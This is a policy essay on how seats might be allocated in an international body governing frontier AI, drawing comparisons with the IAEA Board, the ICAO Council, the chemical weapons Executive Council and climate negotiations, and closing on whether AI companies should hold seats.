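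Part of CEPA's criticism is now out of date, because Germany, Italy and the EU have signed. But the newer members make the criteria harder to identify. Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal have joined, and none of them is among the 47 countries and territories that Liu and Turobov profile, though Panama at least controls an important shipping route. No African country has joined, including DR Congo and South Africa, which are both profiled.

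A smaller group has since formed inside the larger one. On 15 November, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands were both absent, although TSMC and ASML, which are based there, hold the two tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. If capability were the main criterion, these two governments would have been among the first included.

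Countries may also have to stay out of competing groups to remain in Pax Silica. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to partners, obtained by Reuters in August, under which they could not sign the Pax Silica declaration and belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The likely target was WAICO, the Chinese-led organization, because Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

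The members' duties also seem unequal. CEPA quotes the analyst Pablo Chavez, who objected that Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee while asking its partners to coordinate their export controls.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also combines capability with politics, calling for democracies to pull ahead together in AI infrastructure. A group limited to democracies would exclude China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Excluding China makes sense for countries that want to depend on it less, but it would defeat the purpose of a limit on frontier training, since China is one of only two states that pass the narrowest test.

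### Three lists of the affected

The obvious list for the all-affected principle is the 193 members of the UN. Its advantage is that nobody needs to negotiate it. But it leaves out Taiwan and Kosovo, and Palestine can attend the General Assembly only as a non-voting observer.

A list of all governed territories would admit any authority that governs a population in practice. It would have around 200 members and cover nearly everyone. Governments would argue over breakaway regions such as Somaliland, which many states would refuse to seat for fear of encouraging separatists at home. Some forums already go a little beyond the UN's membership. The Government of the Netherlands' (2023) list of countries that endorsed a 2023 call to action on military AI includes Palestine alongside China and the United States, but not Taiwan.

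Both lists still treat governments as stand-ins for their people, and the Philippines shows how badly this can work. Its government joined Pax Silica in April 2026. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that in November tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed technology hub linked to the group, on a site about the size of 3,000 football fields. Farmers' organizations feared losing their land. Although their country was a member, the people who stood to lose most had nobody in the group to argue their case.

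Some international bodies give seats to groups other than governments. In the Arctic Council, six Indigenous organizations sit beside the eight member states, which must consult them but make the decisions alone. The International Labour Organization goes further and gives each country four delegates with separate votes, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Either model could bring farmers or hospital workers into a body on AI, although someone would have to decide which groups were entitled to a seat.

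A lottery would avoid that choice. If organizers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 178 would come from India, 170 from China and 42 from the United States. Barbados would have roughly a 3 percent chance of getting a seat, so it would do far better if seats were allocated by state.

The table compares these results. The lottery column shows how many of the 1,000 people each place could expect, and the column for other inputs uses the cautious list of sixteen.

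| Claimant | Frontier hosts (2) | Plus chip chokepoints (6) | Plus other inputs (16) | UN members (193) | Governed territories (about 200) | Lottery (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | 42 |
| China | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | 170 |
| Taiwan | None | Seat, if China agrees | Seat, if China agrees | None | Seat, if China agrees | 3 |
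| Netherlands | None | Seat, or a share of an EU seat | Seat, or a share of an EU seat | Seat | Seat | 2 |
| Japan | None | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | 15 |
| South Korea | None, unless "near the frontier" is generous | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | 6 |
| DR Congo | None | None | Seat, if minerals count | Seat | Seat | 14 |
| South Africa | None | None | Seat, if minerals count | Seat | Seat | 8 |
| Barbados | None | None | None | Seat | Seat | Almost certainly none |
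| Filipino farmers near the hub | None | None | None | Only through their government | Only through their government | A small chance each |

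## Technology-weighted seats at the IAEA and ICAO

A body for frontier AI could admit nearly every state while giving more say to those that lead in the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for international flights, both do this. In each, a smaller executive makes most decisions, and some of its seats are reserved for states that lead in the relevant technology.

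### How the IAEA chooses its Board

The IAEA has about 180 members. All of them sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but only 35 sit on the Board of Governors. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, follows seventy years of argument over Article VI of the Agency's Statute, which fills the Board in three steps:

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium.
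2. The Statute divides the world into eight areas. If none of the ten comes from a particular area, the Board also designates that area's most advanced member. This brings the number of designated members to 13.
3. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, half of them each year. Twenty of these seats belong to particular areas, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East, and two float between areas.

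In 1973, when the first step covered nine states instead of ten, the Board's designated members were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. The last three were probably included because the leading nine had no state from Latin America, Africa, or Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

Designated members can return every year, while elected members cannot stand for immediate re-election. In 1969, the United States described the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members".

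The Board has more power than the Conference. According to the text of the Statute in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the Board carries out the Agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the Conference. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, though the budget needs two-thirds. The Board alone designates the 13 technical leaders, approves inspection agreements and decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking one. Amendments to the Statute and the Board's choice of Director General need the Conference's approval. On most other matters, the Conference can only make proposals or ask for reports, unless the Board refers a decision to it.

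### How ICAO chooses its Council

ICAO has 193 members, and its Assembly elects every member of the Council. Article 50 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the organization, tells the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to three kinds of state:

1. states of chief importance in air transport
2. other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, such as air traffic control
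3. other states whose election ensures that every major region has a place

The Assembly votes on the three categories in turn, normally every three years, under the procedure described in ICAO's *Supporting documentation for the election of four additional Member States* (2026). From 2004 to 2019 it filled 11 seats in the first category, 12 in the second and 13 in the third. Each state votes by secret ballot for no more candidates than there are seats, and a candidate needs votes from more than half of the states voting. If too many candidates pass that mark, those with the most votes win. If too few do, the Assembly votes again. A state that loses in one category can stand in the next.

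Article 50 does not define "chief importance", so governments decide by majority vote whether a state qualifies for a seat on that basis. Each Council member must also keep a full-time delegation in Montreal at its own expense, and some neighbouring states share that cost by taking turns holding a seat.

### One enlargement in force and one stuck

ICAO's Council now has 40 seats. The Assembly agreed in 2016 to expand it from 36, but the change needed 128 ratifications. Ecuador supplied the last on 12 June 2026, as ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) reports. In November the Assembly filled the new seats, all in the regional category, in a single ballot. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

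In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected, but the change is not in force. Two-thirds of the Agency's members must accept it, which in 2025 meant 120 states, and only 68 had. Mayhew notes that the target keeps rising as new members join. It rose by 24 between 2007 and 2025, more than one a year, while acceptances rose from 60 to 68 between 2017 and 2025, one a year. At those rates the amendment will never take effect.

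It also requires the Board and the Conference to agree, each by a 90 percent majority, on a list that puts every member in one of the eight areas. Area groups choose whom to admit, and 12 members still belong to none and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had no group for three decades until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 Conference.

### Do the seats follow capability?

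China's record is the best evidence that these seats follow capability. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed to create another designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion", although members had failed for seven years to agree on more elected seats. At ICAO, China was in the second category until 2001 and moved up to the first in 2004, as its airlines grew.

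But the rest of ICAO's top category has hardly changed. Of the ten states that won seats in it in 2025, nine had already stood for election in it in 1971. The United Arab Emirates, whose Dubai airport handles more international passengers than any other, holds a seat in the regional category. States choose which category to stand in, so the Emirates might win a top-category seat if it tried, but a seat's category is a poor guide to the importance of the state that holds it.

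The IAEA's Latin American seat supports the same conclusion. Brazil held it in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the General Conference elected the other country to the Board. It is more likely that the two rivals took turns than that the technological lead kept switching between them.

Members have tried to replace this sort of bargaining with a formula. In 1956 Egypt argued that countries claiming to be ahead in atomic energy should have to prove it. A working group in 1988 considered six ways to share out seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production or financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. An expert group set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much each should count. The outgoing Board therefore still decides which members are "most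 advanced", and it used that discretion in 1977 to remove South Africa from its seat.

### South Africa in 1977

South Africa had held a designated seat since the first Board in 1957. In 1976 the General Conference, where opposition to apartheid was strong, passed a resolution to press the Board over that seat. The South African delegate replied, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Statute allowed only two criteria: nuclear advancement (including uranium production) and location. He had a good case based on the wording of Article VI.

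The Board nevertheless gave the seat to Egypt in June 1977. South Africa mined uranium on a large scale and was enriching it, while Egypt had one small research reactor. The real reason, as Sudan's delegate later explained, was that a government opposed to the rest of Africa was unfit to represent the continent permanently.

In December 1979 the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, went further and refused to let the South African delegation take part at all. IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980) lists the vote as 49 to 24, with 9 abstentions. Most of the technical leaders were on the losing side. Of the twelve states that had held designated seats in 1973, nine voted against the exclusion, including South Africa itself, while India and the Soviet Union voted for it and Brazil abstained.

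Before the vote, the Director General had warned the Conference what it might lose. The Agency was inspecting South Africa's only operating reactor and had begun talks about a planned commercial enrichment plant, but it had no access to the pilot plant already running. South Africa used uranium from that pilot plant in six nuclear weapons. Its weapons work had begun before 1977, so losing the seat didn't cause it, but losing the seat didn't help inspectors gain access either. The country later dismantled the weapons and accepted full inspections in 1991. After apartheid it returned to the Board, and its ambassador became chairman in 2016 (IAEA, *Ambassador Tebogo Seokolo of South Africa Takes Over as New Chairman*, 2016).

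### Russia in 2022 and 2025

The Soviet Union, and then Russia, had stood in the category for states of chief importance in air transport at every regular ICAO election since 1971. In 2022, months after the invasion of Ukraine, eleven states stood for the eleven seats in that category and ten won. Russia lost because it did not get votes from more than half of the states voting.

The Assembly moved the empty seat to the regional category and declared that this would set no precedent. Three years later it did the same thing again. In 2025 Russia tried all three categories, and ICAO's lists show how close to automatic a seat was for everyone else:

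| Category in 2025 | Candidates | Seats available | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief importance in air transport | 11 | 11 | Russia |
| Largest contribution to facilities | 13 | 12 | Russia |
| Regional representation | 15 | 14 | Russia |

Sanctions had reduced Russian airlines' international business, but Russia still controlled the airspace on the shortest routes between Europe and East Asia. It also remained an ICAO member, with all of a member's duties. In May 2025 the Council, on which Russia had no seat, found that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

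In both cases other governments decided that a capable state had behaved too badly to hold a position of honour. Those decisions may have been right, but if the United States or China lost its seat on a frontier AI body in the same way, it would keep its data centres and might stop cooperating with the rules. Neither government is likely to join such a body without some guarantee against losing its seat.

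### Seats for large chemical industries

The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to tie some seats on its 41-member Executive Council to a measurable standard. Each region gets a fixed number of seats, some of which should go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries in the region, according to internationally published data. These industry seats make up three of Africa's nine, four of Asia's nine, one of Eastern Europe's five, three of the seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and five of the ten for Western Europe and others. The last seat on the Council alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean.

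| | IAEA Board | ICAO Council | Chemical weapons Executive Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Seats linked to technology or industry | 13 | 22 in the 2025 election | 16 |
| Test | "Most advanced", undefined | "Chief importance" or largest contribution, undefined | Size of chemical industry, from published data |
| Who applies it | The outgoing Board | All members, by secret ballot | The regional group, then all members by election |

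Ranking states within a region is sensible because it guarantees that each region sends some members who understand the industry and are subject to the inspections. The published data also make it harder to exaggerate the size of an industry. But the Convention also lets regional groups consider "other regional factors", and the full membership still elects the members. In November 2023 Russia, which has the largest chemical industry in the Eastern European group, failed to win re-election.

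### A draft clause for an AI body

An equivalent clause for frontier AI, closely modelled on the IAEA's, might read as follows:

> The Board shall have 25 members. (a) The outgoing Board shall designate the five members most advanced in frontier AI. (b) It shall also designate the most advanced member from each of the five UN regional groups that has none of those five. (c) The Assembly, in which every member has one vote, shall elect the rest.

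This standard would be hard to apply to AI, because "most advanced" could refer to the models a country builds, the chips it can make or how widely its people use AI.

| Meaning of "most advanced" | Likely first five | Notable absence |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | United States, China, South Korea and two others, perhaps Britain and France | Taiwan, Netherlands |
| Making chips and chipmaking machines | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | China |
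| Number of people using AI | Probably India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Brazil | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea |
| Share of people using AI | Probably small, rich countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | China, and perhaps the United States |

On the first reading, one or two model releases could change who holds the last two seats on the Board, because South Korea is a distant third in notable models and the countries behind it have even fewer.

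The chip reading is worse because it leaves out China, one of the two countries that a limit on frontier training cannot do without. Part (b) would not give China a seat, since Japan and South Korea would already represent the Asia-Pacific group. If the treaty admitted only UN members, Taiwan would drop out and China might take the fifth place, so China's seat would depend on a decision about Taiwan's status.

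The regional step would also be hard to apply. If the first five all came from the Western and Asia-Pacific groups, the Board would have to choose the most advanced member in Africa, where there are hardly any frontier models to compare, so it would need another measure, such as data centres. In the Eastern European group, the most advanced member might well be Russia. The Board would then have to either designate Russia, which ICAO's members have twice declined to elect, or ignore its own clause, as the IAEA's Board did in 1977.

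Combining the measures into one index only moves the dispute to the weights. Suppose France, the Netherlands and India are competing for the last designated seat, and an agency gives them these invented scores out of 100:

| State | Models | Chips | Use | Total if models count half | Total if chips count half | Total if use counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 36 | 20 | 56 | **37** | 33 | 42 |
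| Netherlands | 4 | 88 | 40 | 34 | **55** | 43 |
| India | 16 | 8 | 88 | 32 | 30 | **50** |

In each case, the other two measures count for a quarter apiece. Each state wins under one of the sets of weights, and its government would know which set it needed before the negotiation began. The IAEA's expert group had a list of criteria that many could accept, but it got stuck on how much weight to give each one.

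Drafters could avoid a single ranking by dividing seats into categories, as ICAO does. A few seats could go to states that host frontier developers, a few to states that control a step in chipmaking, and a few to states that depend heavily on foreign models. Negotiators would have to agree on the number of seats in each category, but that is easier than agreeing on a formula, and ICAO's Assembly does it before every regular election. They would also have to settle who decides which states qualify. An outgoing Board would tend to protect its members, while a vote of all states would not guarantee seats for the strongest capability holders. Naming the United States and China in the treaty would guarantee their seats, but they would keep them even if they lost their lead.

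### An executive under an assembly

The seats reserved for technical leaders on the IAEA Board let them block some decisions but not run the Agency. If every member votes, the 22 elected states can outvote the 13 designated ones on an ordinary question. A budget needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, so the designated states can block it if they act together. Belgium said openly in 1985 that no reform had a chance unless it preserved this "blocking third". The stalled enlargement would strengthen it by raising the designated states' share of the Board from 37 to 42 percent.

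No single state has a veto on the IAEA Board. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against. An AI body built like this would require Washington and Beijing to accept that a majority could outvote them, which goes well beyond anything they have agreed to on AI so far.

Supporters of the capability-holder principle could find some encouragement in how the IAEA began. Twelve countries negotiated the draft Statute in Washington in 1956 and gave important seats to states like themselves. Eleven of them received designated seats on the first Board. The twelfth, Belgium, whose uranium came from its colony in the Congo, was on a short list of producers that would take turns on the Board. India, though one of the twelve, warned during the talks that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries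 would create a new colonial situation.

But the twelve received comments from 40 governments on an earlier draft, and 86 states then debated the text at a conference in New York. The wider group changed little, and it rejected attempts to guarantee more seats for Africa and the Middle East. It did establish a General Conference in which every member has a vote. The General Conference later voted to enlarge the Board's elected side in 1961, 1970 and 1999, although the 1999 change is still waiting for acceptances. This history supports letting a small group write the first draft and hold a strong position in the executive, but it gives no example of capability holders governing a technology through a closed body of their own.

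It also doesn't solve the hardest part of the AI problem, which is that a Board limiting frontier training would have to restrain its own designated members in the activity that earned them their seats. The IAEA's most powerful designated members have nuclear weapons, but the Agency's rules do not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors, and the Board they sit on mostly checks other countries. ICAO's standards do apply to its leading members, but a state can opt out of a standard by giving notice, and every country with an airline already has a strong reason to comply because its planes need to land abroad.

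## What climate negotiations show about small groups and universal forums

Climate negotiators have also had to ask the strongest states to limit an activity they profit from. Since governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, they have bargained in meetings of nearly 200 parties and in groups as small as two, so climate policy offers a record of both universal forums and small groups.

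### Consensus among 198 parties

The European Union and 197 states belong to the UN climate convention and meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). At the first COP, in 1995, they could not agree on a voting rule, and they have since applied their draft rules of procedure without one. Major decisions therefore need consensus, meaning that no party formally objects when the chair brings down the gavel.

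The chair has some room for judgment. In Cancún in 2010, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared a package adopted over Bolivia's objection, on the grounds that consensus does not mean unanimity. A chair would find it much harder to overrule China or Saudi Arabia, so in practice a large state's veto counts for more than a small one's.

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to amend the convention so that parties could vote when consensus failed, but states that rely on their veto can use it to block such a change. The parties put the proposal on hold again at COP31 in November 2026 (Goodfellow, *The COP we need*, 2026). Petri and Karlas, in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (2025), consider majority voting highly unlikely and call the consensus requirement the biggest obstacle to any significant reform.

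### Five groups and their results

The shares of world emissions in this table are approximate and refer to the period when each group did its main work.

| Group | Members | Share of emissions | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | 198 parties | Nearly all | Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement, loss and damage fund |
| Major Economies Forum | 17, counting the EU as one | 80% | Leaders' support for a 2 °C limit in 2009 |
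| Final drafters of the Copenhagen Accord (2009) | United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa | 50% | A 2 °C limit and voluntary targets |
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | 7 | 50% | Technology projects; closed after five years |
| United States and China (2014) | 2 | Over 40% | Joint announcement of national targets |

The Copenhagen conference is the most useful comparison because the same governments tried both methods within a fortnight. Nearly two weeks of talks among all the parties produced no treaty. At the end, about 25 leaders worked on a short text, and the five states in the table settled the final compromise. They accepted a 2 °C limit on warming but left each government to choose its own emissions target. When the text reached the full conference, several states objected, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, and the conference took note of it without adopting it.

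Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, accepts that the small group got further than the full conference, but argues that it did so by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the cuts among the main emitters. The five also needed the other parties, because their accord gained formal standing only when the full conference included most of its content in the Cancún decisions a year later.

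The United States set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that gave binding targets to rich countries only. The Partnership had enough members to affect global emissions, but Falkner finds that it had little discernible effect on them, partly because governments sceptical of urgent climate action led it. The Major Economies Forum covered still more of the world's emissions, but its members never divided up the cuts either. Happaerts studied the Forum, the G20 and a bloc of four emerging economies, and concluded that such clubs played only a limited role and that other developing countries lost influence as the rising powers gained it.

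The United States and China may have achieved more, relative to their number, than any other small group. In November 2014, after nine months of bilateral talks, they announced emissions targets together, and many observers thought this improved the chances of an agreement in Paris the following year. The two governments worked out what they could accept, and the universal forum then asked every other country for a target too.

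### Victor, Eckersley and Falkner

The political scientist David Victor, in *The Case for Climate Clubs*, favours starting with small groups of countries and adding members. He expects a few countries to agree more easily than many on border tariffs for the carbon emitted in making imported goods. Better trade rules would then give developing countries a reason to join. Victor also points out that a handful of countries account for most technological change, so they could coordinate support for new technology without waiting for the rest.

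Which countries should be in the group is less obvious. Falkner found proposals for groups of two to twenty members. By his count, only China, the United States, the EU, Russia and India were in the world's top ten for emissions, economic output and population, while another twelve countries were in the top ten on one or two of those measures. Lists of states that hold AI capability also vary in length depending on the measures used.

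In 2012 the political theorist Robyn Eckersley suggested another basis for choosing members. According to Fair Observer's summary, she objected to "exclusive minilateralism", in which great powers strike deals, often at the last minute, that other countries tend not to see as legitimate. *Exclusive Minilateralism* (McGee 2011) had applied the same term to the selective climate forums of the period. Eckersley instead proposed a Climate Council of 8 to 23 members, drawn from the states most capable of acting, those most responsible for emissions and those most vulnerable to the effects. The Council would negotiate first, and all the parties to the convention would then decide whether to adopt the result. A few vulnerable states would therefore take part in the negotiations while the text could still be changed.

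Falkner separates the benefits that people expect from small groups, because each benefit requires different members. A group meant to make bargaining easier needs the main emitters. He expects only modest gains from such a group, since the same governments would still disagree about who should bear the costs.

A group meant to reward its members with benefits outsiders cannot have, such as cheap technology or freedom from tariffs, needs governments that already want to act. Falkner thinks such benefits can strengthen a coalition of the willing but will not win over a reluctant great power.

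Eckersley's Council aims instead to make the UN process legitimate to both strong and weak states. Falkner objects that including vulnerable states would bring the old disputes into the Council. He also doubts that the great powers want special seats. They mostly want freedom to set their own targets, which the Paris Agreement later gave them in a forum open to everyone.

### Nordhaus's club with tariffs

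In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out what it would take to change a reluctant government's interests. He starts with countries that act alone. Suppose one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage to the world, and a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers a tenth of the damage. If that country considers only its own losses, it will charge its polluters $2.50 a tonne instead of $25.

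If each country sets its carbon price in its own interest, the average price is the ideal price multiplied by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of the world economy. For ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1², so the average price would be 10 percent of the ideal. For the real distribution of national economies, it would be about 12 percent.

Members of Nordhaus's club would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Very poor countries might be excused from the carbon price until their incomes rose.

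He tested the club on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. In one example, the United States considers joining other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club has no tariffs, but $44.1 billion better off if the club has a 4 percent tariff. Much of that difference is the $36.7 billion the United States gains by taxing imports from countries still outside, so part of the members' gain comes at the outsiders' expense.

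Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent, and looked for coalitions that no group of regions would want to leave or join. He found such coalitions in 38 of the 44 cases.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions at tariffs of about 2% or more |
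| $50 | 36% | 13 of 15 regions at a 6% tariff |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

No region joined at any price when the tariff was zero. When the model had no penalties and started with the rich countries that had Kyoto Protocol targets, the coalition collapsed in every run until each country was acting alone again.

At medium tariffs, a club that required a carbon price of $100 achieved a lower average carbon price than one that required $50, because most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join. The cost of joining rises steeply with the required carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

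The model also shows why it matters who writes the rules. If emissions cause $25 of damage a tonne and the tariff is 5 percent, South Africa would be best off with a club price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the EU with $38. A club founded by Europeans would probably choose a price that suited Europe and then penalize South Africa for not adopting it.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he thought this would require changes to trade law. Falkner finds this unrealistic. When the EU planned to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, the United States, China and India all challenged it. In a later paper, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl still describe clubs with sanctions as untested.

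The closest real example of a penalty on outsiders is the EU's border charge on carbon-intensive imports, which has applied in full since January 2026. The charge is based on the carbon emitted in making each product, and Nordhaus found that this design does little to make countries join a climate club. The G7's Climate Club, launched in 2022, has no penalties for outsiders.

### What the most threatened states won

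Small island states produce less than 1 percent of the world's emissions, so a club of major emitters would have had no reason to include them. They won a temperature goal and a fund in the universal forum.

At Copenhagen, small island states asked for a limit of 1.5 °C and got only a promise to consider it in a later review. In 2015 the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, organized a coalition that came to include the EU and the United States. The Paris Agreement then committed its parties to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The islands needed powerful allies for this, but the five countries that drafted the Copenhagen Accord probably would not have chosen that number on their own.

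The loss and damage fund took longer. Vanuatu proposed in 1991, on behalf of the islands, that industrial countries pay for losses from rising seas, and the parties agreed to create the fund in 2022. By late 2025 governments had pledged less than $1 billion to it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) cites a $20 million claim by Nepal that covers only 0.7 percent of the cost of its floods.

The vulnerable states had much less success with emissions. The UN process probably kept them somewhat lower than they would otherwise have been, but the world emitted over 60 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025 than in 1990. The UN Environment Programme now considers warming above 1.5 °C unavoidable, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The islands got their goal into a treaty, but they could not make China or the United States burn less coal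 and oil. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

### The collapse at Antalya

COP31 ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without the overall political decision that usually closes a COP. This had not happened since Copenhagen. Saudi Arabia led a group of oil exporters, joined by Russia, that refused any mention of fossil fuels. The hosts left fossil fuels out of the text, and other parties then rejected it. The objectors included the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize, according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026).

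Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research counts more than 130 parties that refused the text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, argue that the EU caused the failure by insisting on the fossil fuel language, and that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Neither source is neutral, since the EU's parliament publishes the first account and the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, publishes the second. Some of the 130 may have wanted stronger language without being willing to block the deal over it. In any case, the countries most exposed to climate change did not all want the same thing.

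Voting might not have saved the conference from failure. If 130 parties truly opposed the text, it would have failed under majority rule too. Those parties could have passed their own version by a simple majority, but they would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority (about 132 votes if every state took part) or a three-quarters majority (about 148). Even if a transition away from fossil fuels had won the vote, the result would not have obliged Saudi Arabia to pump less oil.

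Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries adopted a target of getting 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes to how the UN supports the talks, including year-round diplomacy and more advice to host governments. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that the changes keep consensus decision-making.

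### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI capability is concentrated in fewer states than emissions are. The 17 members of the Major Economies Forum account for about 80 percent of emissions, while the United States and China alone have between 80 and 90 percent of AI computing power. The climate record suggests that having so few parties will help less than it appears to. Falkner argues that a few leaders could agree quickly at Copenhagen because they left out how to divide the burdens. The same explanation fits the talks between the United States and China, which have produced an incident channel but no limits on training.

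His doubt about special seats also applies to AI. A government that wants to leave AI alone, as Donald Trump said he did in September, may not give up its freedom of action for a reserved seat on a council, however exclusive.

Frontier AI offers coalition members better rewards than climate policy does. A stable climate benefits everyone, so Nordhaus had to borrow tariffs from trade policy, whereas MIRI's coalition would withhold chips, which outsiders need in order to break the rule. But in Nordhaus's results, penalties worked at low carbon prices and failed at $100. That should worry anyone who hopes for a halt to frontier training, because some governments might see giving up superintelligence as a greater sacrifice than any carbon price. China also makes some of its own chips, so a chip embargo would hurt it less than it would hurt Brazil.

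Measurement is harder in AI. Officials can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Nordhaus could therefore build his club around a single number. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of operations used in training, which becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Inspectors could confirm that a company had kept to a limit on training operations and still not know how dangerous its model was. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit, which would be very slow if nearly 200 governments had to agree each time.

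The largest difference between climate change and AI is how the harm arrives. A year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions adds roughly 0.02 °C of warming. A failed COP does damage, but governments can try again the next year, and cuts in some countries help even if others make none. An AI catastrophe might come from one project in one year. Nordhaus left sudden catastrophe out of his model and warned that it would raise different design problems.

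Partial membership could still help. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined chance is about 18 percent, and it would fall to about 4 percent if a coalition made eight of the projects completely safe. But if the two projects outside the coalition were reckless, with a 10 percent chance each, the combined chance would start at 31 percent and fall only to 19 percent. A climate coalition should try to include the largest emitters, but for an AI coalition it matters at least as much to include the most careless developers, who may not be the largest.

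States without frontier AI developers can take some encouragement from the small island states. In a universal forum, they might win a standard for judging the states that hold the capability, or a fund for countries that suffer an AI-enabled cyberattack. But the islands could point to tide gauges and flooded homes year after year while they built their case. Countries that fear an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI may have no smaller disasters to point to, and a fund like the one Vanuatu waited 31 years for would be of little use after a catastrophe that struck both donors and claimants.

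## Frontier AI companies as claimants to a seat

The first people to see signs that an AI model is dangerous usually work for the company that built it. That company can also stop a training run or delay a release, which most governments cannot do. If capability determines who gets a seat in a rule-making body, OpenAI and Anthropic may have a better claim than Belgium or Barbados.

### What companies know and control

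Frontier companies know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He has an interest in making this point, but it is hard to dispute. Companies also own most of the computing power, and their staff would have to carry out any rule. A limit on training works only if engineers keep to it, and an incident is reported only if someone who saw it comes forward.

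Control over frontier models is a weaker ground for a seat than it looks, because a government can usually order a company on its territory to cooperate. When the United States restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it needed the company to comply, whether or not the company agreed. Governments have a harder time compelling companies to share what they know, because officials cannot demand a report on a danger they have never heard of.

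### Owners, rivals and nationality

A company with a vote would be voting on rules that restrict it. The United States and China would have a similar conflict of interest, but a government is at least supposed to protect the people a disaster would hurt, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its owners.

Those owners had a great deal at stake in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to reassure investors and governments at the same time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its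 share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. This is some evidence that a company will postpone a large financial gain, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

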